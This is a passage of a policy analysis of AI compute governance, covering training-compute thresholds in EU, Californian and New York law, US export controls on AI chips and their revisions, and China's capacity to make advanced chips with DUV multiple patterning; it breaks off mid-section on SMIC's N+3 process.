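At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour, that run costs $17.5 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $175 million. Both costs halve if the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. These figures are for the final run only and exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

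The next table assumes that rents fall in line with the long-run improvement in price-performance, 32 per cent a year.

| Cost of the final run | End of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $17.5 million | $5.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $175 million | $58 million | $14 million |

If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year instead, 10²⁶ FLOP will cost about $35 million in 2030. But rental prices don't always follow hardware progress. They rose about 30 per cent in 2026, which cancelled nearly a year of improvement at the long-run rate. A continued memory shortage could keep them high for several more years, and a glut could bring them down suddenly.

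As training gets cheaper, smaller companies come under rules written for the largest ones. A medium-sized European firm could afford a $6 million run, but the evaluations, risk assessments and security measures the EU requires might cost it a large fraction of that. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex.

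### Better algorithms let abilities slip under the line

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, for example by choosing better training data or by using only part of the model for each token. This algorithmic progress changes which models a FLOP threshold covers, even if nobody builds a faster chip.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. That matches what OpenAI found in 2020 for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues, found a faster rate for language models, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months). Both estimates predate most work on reasoning models,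 so the current rate could lie outside this range.

Today's largest run, at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is 20 times the American thresholds and 200 times the EU's. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 to 16 months, developers will be able to match that run's model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in about three to six years, and with less than 10²⁵ in five to ten. The thresholds would then miss models as capable as the best of 2026. These dates do not depend on the growth of computing power, but they assume that the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls at the same rate as the compute needed for general performance. Some efficiency improvements may work well only in large runs, which would give regulators more time.

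Slower chip improvement would therefore help with only one of the two problems. Fewer models would cross the line each year, but much of the remaining progress would come from algorithms, which a FLOP count does not measure. The next table breaks down the growth to 2030 in "effective compute", which combines compute and algorithmic gains. It lists each source of growth in factors of ten and shows how much of the total a regulator would see by counting operations.

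| Growth from 2026 to 2030 | Trend continues | Gradual slowdown | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 256× | 81× | 6× |
| Algorithms | 8–64× | 8–64× | 8–64× |
| Share visible in a FLOP count | 57–73% | 51–68% | 30–46% |

GPT-5 shows how a shortage of chips can lead to progress that barely registers in training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI instead relied on post-training, which added little to the operation count.

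The difference between the scenarios is probably smaller than the table shows. Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use a large share of their chips. If spending stayed flat, they could run fewer experiments, and algorithmic progress would slow too. AI that can do research could offset this by finding more improvements with the same number of experiments.

### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation

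The laws cover reinforcement learning better than critics sometimes assume. California and New York both explicitly count the compute used for it, along with compute used for fine-tuning and other changes the developer makes to an earlier model. PPC Land reports that the EU counts compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including compute used to generate synthetic training data.

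It is less clear whether to count attempts that a developer generates and then discards. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so generation makes up a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every attempt. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, generation makes up 77 per cent. In that case, two developers could do identical work and report totals that differ by a factor of about three, depending on whether they include the discarded attempts.

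According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The rule spares small firms that adapt existing models, but the exemption grows as frontier models take more compute to train. A company could use more than 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and still not count as a provider. At present this matters mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can't freely modify closed ones.

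In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU's guidelines add the original model's compute to the total for a distilled version, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. So if a company distils a model of 10²⁶ FLOP into one that takes 10²⁴, the smaller model still counts as more than 10²⁶. The state laws don't mention distillation, and a separately trained small model may not count as a modification of the large one. The EU's rule is also difficult to apply when a developer distils a competitor's closed model, since the developer may not know how much compute the competitor used.

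None of the thresholds covers inference. A developer can get better results without adding to a model's training compute by letting the model reason for longer or running many copies of it together. In 2026 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than its raw computing power, so a model that was harmless when trained can become more dangerous as inference gets cheaper.

### Is a poor proxy still a good filter?

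In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Newer small models often beat older ones many times their size. She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments do use thresholds, she wrote, they should update them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

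Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter for selecting models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and outsiders can partly check the estimate. Neither is true of a model's abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes compute as a "very imperfect proxy" because compute predicts capability imperfectly and capability predicts risk imperfectly. It therefore opposes using a compute figure to decide directly whether a developer may release a model.

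The two sides disagree more about the threshold's purpose than about the facts. A first filter can catch too many models, because most of them need only a brief check, but it must not miss dangerous ones. Hooker's examples of capable small models suggest that a compute threshold eventually will. For now, the leading developers have so much compute that their main models are very likely to cross every threshold, so Heim and Koessler's defence holds for the frontier. That defence will be much weaker for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP between about 2029 and 2032, when algorithmic progress could allow developers to match today's best models with less compute than that.

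Hooker's criticism applies more to the EU than to California, where crossing the threshold alone requires a developer to do little more than publish a web page and report incidents. The EU's threshold is also fixed, while the standard it represents changes. Heim and Koessler note that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could meet that definition in 2023 but would be unlikely to in 2026. Its provider can contest the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, and more providers will have good grounds to do so each year. But only the EU has a remedy for dangerous models below the threshold, because the Commission can designate them individually.

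### Revising the number

Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run and wants to change it before it falls to a hundredth. The regulator would have to act every 20 months if the trend continues, every 25 months if growth slows gradually, and every five years if spending stays flat. A yearly review would be frequent enough in every scenario, provided that it led to changes.

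The EU has so far been slow to update its threshold. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans for an update, according to Bertuzzi. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that the Commission had still not committed to one in April 2026, although experts and governments had urged it to. By July the threshold was still 10²⁵. The delay is a bad sign for California and New York, which need a new law to change their thresholds, whereas the Commission does not.

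Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would remove about 15 well-known models a year from the Commission's workload, and probably many lesser-known ones. It would also shorten the time until developers can match the abilities of today's frontier models with less compute than the threshold, from 5–10 years to 3–6. The Commission could avoid some of this trade-off by keeping a light duty such as notification at 10²⁵ and raising the threshold only for the expensive duties.

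### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Instead of fixing a threshold, a regulator could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. The workload would stay manageable however fast training compute grew, and nobody would have to revise the threshold.

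But models with a given ability would soon fall below such a threshold, because the threshold would rise while the compute needed for that ability fell. In the gradual slowdown, developers could match the best models of 2026 while staying below the threshold after 13 to 17 months. With flat spending, it would take 18 to 28 months. Such a threshold suits duties that concern only the most advanced systems. It works poorly against a specific danger, such as help with making biological weapons, because that danger doesn't shrink when better models appear.

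A threshold set relative to the frontier would be hard to apply. California's law directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can check before training and that outsiders can verify. Developers and outsiders would both struggle to check a relative threshold, since the compute used in the largest run is usually a trade secret. One company could also release its competitors from the rules by training a single enormous model, because that would raise the threshold.

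### Rules based on money or on the developer

Two earlier bills used both compute and cost thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a similar test in the first version of the RAISE Act.

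At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 5.7 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ 8-bit ones. The compute that a fixed dollar limit allows grows about 32 per cent a year as hardware gets cheaper, so it takes more than eight years to grow tenfold. If spending on chips stays flat, the cost of the largest run roughly doubles between 2026 and 2030, so the limit falls behind only slowly. If the trend continues instead, that cost triples every year and the limit soon falls far behind.

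New York has since amended its Act to define a large developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Chip progress does not directly affect the $500 million revenue threshold, and small firms remain exempt when training gets cheap. The new test also covers whatever a large developer does with its models, including internal use, if the developer has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

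A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded company with little revenue. Investors could pay for a $175 million training run today, and a similar run might cost $58 million by 2030. The company would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it would not need a safety framework. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by counting research and development spending as well as revenue.

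### Testing what models can do

Tests of dangerous abilities come much closer than compute thresholds to measuring what regulators care about, and they can catch an efficient small model that falls below every threshold. They matter most if growth in computing power slows, because operation counts would then reflect less than half of the progress.

Developers can run tests only once there is a model to test, so tests can't help a government decide which training runs to watch. Thorough tests also take time and expertise, so regulators need some way to choose which models to examine. If the trend continues, at least 55 new models a year will pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, not counting later versions of each one. The obvious ways to choose among them are by compute and company size, with spot checks of smaller models that do unusually well on public benchmarks.

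Test results also go out of date. A model that fails a test with an hour of computing may pass with a hundred hours, or with better software around it, and cheaper inference makes both more likely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open-weight models match the leading closed models in cyberattack skills after six to seven months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testers have to judge what it will be able to do on the hardware available several years later.

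## How do export controls measure a chip, and how quickly do those measures date?

Export controls usually measure what a single chip can do, whereas compute thresholds count the operations in a training run. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the limits almost every year since. Chip designers kept making products that stayed within the limits, and buyers found ways to use restricted chips without importing them.

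A fixed limit on chips gets stricter as hardware improves. A limit that once blocked only the best data-centre chips starts to block ordinary ones, and the best chip a Chinese company may buy falls further behind the best one sold elsewhere. This holds only while China's own factories can't make chips better than the limit allows.

### TPP and performance density

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance:

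**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest score counts. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Its 16-bit speed is half as high and gives the same score.

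The other measure relates that score to the amount of silicon:

**performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres**

Only dies with finFETs or newer transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. Without a density limit, a designer could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and sell them together.

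### The chips that designers built under each limit

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two limits. One was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, just below the A100's 4,992. The other was a total data rate of 600 gigabytes per second to other chips, exactly the A100's link speed. Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the computing performance the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800.

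Developers could work around the slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers reserved some of each chip's cores for managing communication and overlapped data transfers with calculation.

BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, as Shah (2023) explains in a summary for the law firm Finnegan. The new rule had these limits:

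| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 4,800 or more | any |
| Main | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A TPP of 1,600 is a third of the main limit. At a density of 5.92, a chip with that TPP would measure 270 square millimetres, about a third of the largest die a lithography machine can print. The rule therefore covered the smaller chips a designer would get by splitting an A100 into three. The lower level applied only to data-centre chips, but the rule also covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, because its TPP of about 5,300 exceeds the main limit. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities involved in developing AI chips, so foundries needed a licence to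 supply them.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both lower limits. The company disabled most of the arithmetic units on an H100-sized die but gave the chip faster memory than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second. The H20 is about a seventh as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, but it can be about 20 per cent faster when generating text for a few users at a time, because memory limits the speed of that task. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link bandwidth, but it began to allow sales again a few months later.

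BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published that December, made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a controlled item in its own right. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of a stack's area. One of the H100's stacks reaches about 6. BIS set the limit low enough to cover all HBM then in production, so no manufacturer could comply by slowing its product slightly. Memory already packaged with a processor did not count, so Nvidia could still ship the H20. The rule mainly affected Chinese companies that design their own chips and need HBM for them.

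### Why foundries have to presume the worst

All these limits depend on someone measuring the chip honestly. A foundry sees the layout of a die but may not know how fast the finished chip will run or who will use it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes two ways around the rules. A Chinese customer could give the foundry a false classification for its chip, or a company outside China could order the chip on someone else's behalf. In one such case in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after discovering that a chip it had made for Sophgo had ended up at Huawei, which is under strict US trade restrictions.

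BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. A foundry now has to presume that any logic chip it makes at 16 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip. In the rule's original form, it could overcome the presumption in two main ways:

- **A trusted designer.** As the law firm WSGR explains, a government committee approves designers after it reviews their compliance record and their links to other companies. Some others counted as authorised for a limited period, which BIS (2026) extended in April by accepting applications until the end of the year.
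- **A small chip.** The foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the figure rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A foundry can estimate the transistor count from die area and process density, so it doesn't have to trust the customer. Unusually, the limit also rises over time, by a third in about the first four years after the rule. That is close to the 1.3-fold gain in logic density that TSMC's roadmap implies from 2025 to 2029, so a phone chip whose transistor count grows only because transistors shrink would stay on the same side of the limit.

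### The H200 exception of January 2026

By 2026 the best chips far exceeded the main limit of 4,800 TPP, and the Trump administration wanted to allow sales of some of the older ones to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The text names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The next table compares the limits with the manufacturers' specifications.

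| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 GB/s | 74% |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 99.6% | 6,000 GB/s | 92% |
| B200 | 40,000 | 190% | 8,000 GB/s | 123% |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 667% | 22,000 GB/s | 338% |

AMD's chip falls just under the limits, while Nvidia could raise the H200's speed by a third and stay within them. BIS probably set the limits by rounding up from the two products' specifications rather than by judging how much computing power would be dangerous.

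An exporter has to meet further conditions:

- Exports of the chip to China and Macau, counted in total TPP, may not exceed 50 per cent of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the chip's launch. If they have received a million H200s, China can get at most 500,000.
- Exports may not delay any existing or new US order for the company's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
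- The exporter must certify that the exports won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- An independent US laboratory must check a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must have security measures, screen its customers and keep military users out.

The 50 per cent cap makes it hard to repeat the H20, because a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no US sales and its cap would therefore be zero. BIS's summary of the rule also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, but the amended regulation does not repeat that condition. The law firm also notes that the United States raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time.

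James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries came only in August because China also required licences. US licences reportedly allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

The gap between the best available chip and what China can buy will keep growing unless BIS raises the limit. Rubin has 6.7 times the permitted TPP. If performance per chip grows 1.6-fold a year, the best chip will reach ten times the limit in the autumn of 2027. Rubin Ultra, due around then with twice Rubin's speed, would exceed that level. If performance grows 20 per cent a year instead, the best chip will not reach ten times the limit until early 2029.

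### Does a licence cost American buyers chips?

How much supply an export order diverts depends on which component is scarce. H200s need little of the scarcest logic because they use a process in TSMC's 5-nanometre family, whereas Rubin uses 3 nanometres, where demand is growing fastest. Even if only 50 dies on each wafer worked, 100,000 H200s would take about 2,000 wafers. By Epoch AI's estimates, TSMC sold about 400,000 wafers at 3 nanometres alone in the last quarter of 2025, and the four large US chip designers used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge logic that year. An exporter could therefore honestly certify that an order for 100,000 H200s diverts almost no wafers.

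Memory, however, is still scarce, and the same four designers already used nearly all the world's HBM in late 2025. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes, about half as much as a B300. The memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 49,000 B300s, which have the 8-bit computing power of more than 120,000 H100s. If only memory limits production, every H200 sold to China deprives other buyers of slightly more computing power than China gains.

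The certificate about diverted capacity refers to foundries, so it leaves out HBM, which comes from memory manufacturers and was scarce in 2025, when logic was plentiful. The condition about delayed orders could cover memory, since a memory shortage delays chips just as a wafer shortage does. But read literally, it would block nearly all exports for as long as US customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. H200s did reach China, so either BIS reads the condition loosely or the chips came from stock that US customers didn't want.

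The losses are small so far. The growth scenarios assume buyers worldwide add 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a loss of 120,000 is 0.4 per cent of the year's total. Ten Chinese buyers with full allowances would cut everyone else's supply by about 4 per cent. That would matter to a small developer waiting for chips, but it would not change who leads in AI. The loss would disappear if new memory factories ended the shortage.

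### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it wasn't allowed to import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated that view in 2014, when few people thought of rented computing as a way to build strategic technology.

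Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad, which has required a licence since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. This left doubt about whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences in the meantime. BIS insisted that the requirement had applied all along.

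BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close these routes. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the political background includes Megaspeed, which had reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

The new rule has three main parts:

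- **Rented compute.** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.
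- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
- **Foundries.** Chip designers based in countries that need a licence, or owned by companies there, have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that their chips are controlled.

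Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The number of chips needed to exceed that limit depends on their generation. The table assumes that Rubin Ultra will have twice the TPP of Rubin.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach the limit | Their maximum power |
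|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (2024) | 15,832 | 758 | 530 kW |
| B200 (2024) | 40,000 | 300 | 360 kW |
| B300 (2025) | 60,000 | 200 | 280 kW |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 86 | 200 kW |
| Rubin Ultra (2027) | 280,000 | 43 | not known |

A rack of 72 Rubin chips scores 10.1 million, just below the limit, so a data centre can rent out one such rack without a licence but not two. If performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, about nine chips will reach the limit in 2031, and a regulator would then be looking for part of a rack instead of a room full of servers.

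The amount of computing the limit allows changes much less. For every chip in the table except the B300, it is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That is half the EU's threshold and about one four-hundredth of the largest run assumed for the end of 2026. The B300's score comes from its 4-bit speed, so 200 of them perform only about 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. The 758 H800s that the limit allows could still have trained DeepSeek's V3 in about five months.

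Several smaller rentals may together far exceed the limit, because it combines data centres only if they are linked, meaning that they share resources and balance their work as a single system. A company that rented 700 H200s at each of 20 separate sites would have 14,000, with each site below the limit. It could not easily train one large model this way, but it could serve customers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, since neither needs much communication between sites. Morrison Foerster advise operators to check whether BIS might treat their sites as linked, and expect the industry to comment on how the total is calculated before the deadline in January 2027.

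Enforcement also relies on what data centres know about their customers. An operator can check who owns a customer, though shell companies make that harder. It can't easily tell whether the customer is running a recommendation system or a language model when both run on the same chips. BIS threatens to restrict exports to countries that tolerate evasion. Technical checks on where chips are and what they compute would provide stronger evidence, but few are ready to use.

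The earlier AI Diffusion Rule also counted total TPP. According to JD Supra, one of the rule's exemptions required exporters to notify BIS of any shipment totaling 3,200,000 TPP or more, equal to about 200 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule, so the limit on rented compute will be the first aggregate limit tested in practice.

The new foundry requirements had the quickest effect. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Many Chinese designers will have to use 28 or 40 nanometres, without HBM or advanced packaging. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that the change threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars, because foundries can no longer rely on customers' specifications. China's Commerce Ministry has warned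 of countermeasures, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Which measures last longest?

One test is how quickly the best chips outgrow a fixed limit. The table uses the growth from the A100 to Rubin.

| Measure | A100 (2020) | Rubin (2026) | Growth per year | Years until the best chip has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 140,000 | 74% | 4.1 |
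| Performance density | 6 | about 85 | 55% | 5.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 55% | 5.3 |
| Transistors per package | 54 billion | 336 billion | 36% | 7.6 |
| Link bandwidth | 0.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 35% | 7.7 |

Link bandwidth failed as a measure within weeks because Nvidia could easily reduce it and customers could work around the loss, even though it should have been the best choice by this test. A measure therefore also needs to be hard to evade.

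A TPP limit dates fastest, but a designer can lower a chip's TPP only by giving up arithmetic performance, which is what the buyer wants. TPP growth may also slow. Much of Rubin's lead comes from wider 8-bit and 4-bit units, and in 16-bit arithmetic alone, TPP rose only 53 per cent a year from the A100 to Rubin. If TPP grew at 20 per cent a year, a limit would take almost 13 years to fall tenfold behind the leading chips. However, a TPP limit doesn't restrict how many chips a buyer can get. Nine H200s match the TPP of one Rubin, so a buyer with enough money and electricity can buy nine of them instead.

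Density works best as a supplement to TPP. A designer can always lower a chip's density by leaving part of the die unused, as Nvidia did with the H20, but still has to pay for that silicon, which costs more when wafers are scarce. On its own, a density limit would eventually catch small, harmless chips made on new nodes, so BIS combined it with a minimum TPP.

Low memory bandwidth is harder to compensate for than slow links between chips. A developer can reorganise a program to send less data between chips, but generating text always requires reading the model from memory. Bandwidth also matters more now that inference uses a larger share of the world's compute. The H20 is the best evidence that a rule needs to cover both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, since a limit on arithmetic alone let through a chip that was better than the H100 at some inference. The limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second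 will come to constrain chip designers, because three of Rubin's eight memory stacks together already exceed it.

The number of transistors grows slowly and is hard to fake, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to performance. A chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,800 at the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors, 5,900 at the H100's, and 12,500 at Rubin's, which is more than twice the main limit of 4,800. A count below 30 billion is therefore a reasonable basis for dropping a presumption, but not for declaring a chip harmless. Designers cannot evade a limit based on the process node by adjusting a chip, but such a limit also becomes less useful over time, because TSMC's 16-nanometre process is more than ten years old and more ordinary products pass the limit each year.

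An aggregate total is likely to last longest, because it limits a customer's computing however manufacturers divide silicon into chips. Larger packages, denser dies and faster memory don't raise the amount of computing it allows, but better algorithms increase what a customer can do with that amount. If they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 8 to 64 by 2030, a limit of 12 million TPP will allow a three-month run equivalent to one of 4 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. This would happen even if chip progress stopped. The total's weakness is enforcement, which gets harder as customers need fewer chips to reach it. BIS could revise per-chip limits every two or three years and the total somewhat less often, but it will need better ways to check the total long before the number is out of date.

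### Are the controls worth their cost?

Supporters of the controls argue that advanced chips are a scarce input to military and intelligence uses of AI, and that the United States controls their supply. BIS cites weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

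The evidence that controls hold China back is fairly good, though none of it is experimental. About 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 per cent to the United States. Chinese companies also spend less, which accounts for part of the gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, and he had little reason to make US policy look effective. The Megaspeed deals suggest that buyers would pay billions of dollars to get around the rules, which they wouldn't do if other chips were just as good, but the deals are also evidence that the rules can be evaded.

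Chip companies reply that controls give away a large market and encourage China to build its own industry. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge on unsold H20s after the government restricted them in April 2025. A month later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. James reports that Chinese chips had taken over most of the market by the time H200s arrived.

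Export controls are only part of the cause of that loss of market share. China's government wanted an independent chip industry before 2022, and it required its own licences for H200s when the United States was willing to sell them. Looser US rules might have slowed the switch to Chinese chips without preventing it. The industry's complaint about side effects is stronger. The foundry rule stops shipments of car and television chips that have no connection to AI, and the companies that design them have to prove that they aren't AI chips before shipments can resume.

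The industry also says that lost sales leave less money for research. This argument is weak during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell the same memory and packaging to other customers. It would be much stronger in a glut, when a chip that can't go to China might not sell at all. Pressure to loosen the limits is therefore likely to be greatest when chips are cheap and plentiful, which is also when Chinese buyers could afford the most.

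## How soon can China make comparable AI chips?

US limits on chip sales hold China back only while its own factories can't make better chips than the US lets it buy. Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should be about as fast as Nvidia's H100 of 2022 and a ninth as fast as Nvidia's Rubin. Quantity is the larger problem, because China has few machines that can print advanced chips, makes little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and has no commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

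### Printing fine patterns without EUV

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chinese fabs have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which work at 193 nanometres. The best of these, immersion machines, keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more tightly. The closest spacing of lines that a single exposure can print is:

**smallest spacing = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

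Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and is 1.35 for immersion machines. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The limit is therefore about 71 nanometres for immersion DUV machines and about 20 for standard EUV machines.

Fabs get below that limit with multiple patterning. One common version works like this:

1. The fab prints parallel lines at a wide spacing.
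2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. It removes the original lines. Two thin lines of film remain for each printed one, so the spacing has halved.
4. It repeats the process to halve the spacing again.
5. It uses further exposures to cut the lines into the shapes that the circuit needs.

Each extra exposure takes up machine time, so a fab with a fixed number of machines produces fewer wafers. Each exposure also has to line up with the earlier patterns to within a few nanometres. If a process needs 30 extra steps and each ruins 1 per cent of the dies, those steps ruin 26 per cent of the dies in total. TrendForce (2025) reports that SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker, has patented a way to reach 5-nanometre-class performance with DUV and quadruple patterning, but that alignment errors increase defects.

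A Chinese team has announced a machine that draws chip patterns with an electron beam. The beam can draw finer lines than DUV light, but it is slow because it draws each pattern bit by bit. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that only EUV combines this kind of precision with the speed mass production needs.

### What SMIC can make

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has taken multiple patterning further than most engineers expected. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examines the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. The chip's closest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 in Intel's latest processors.

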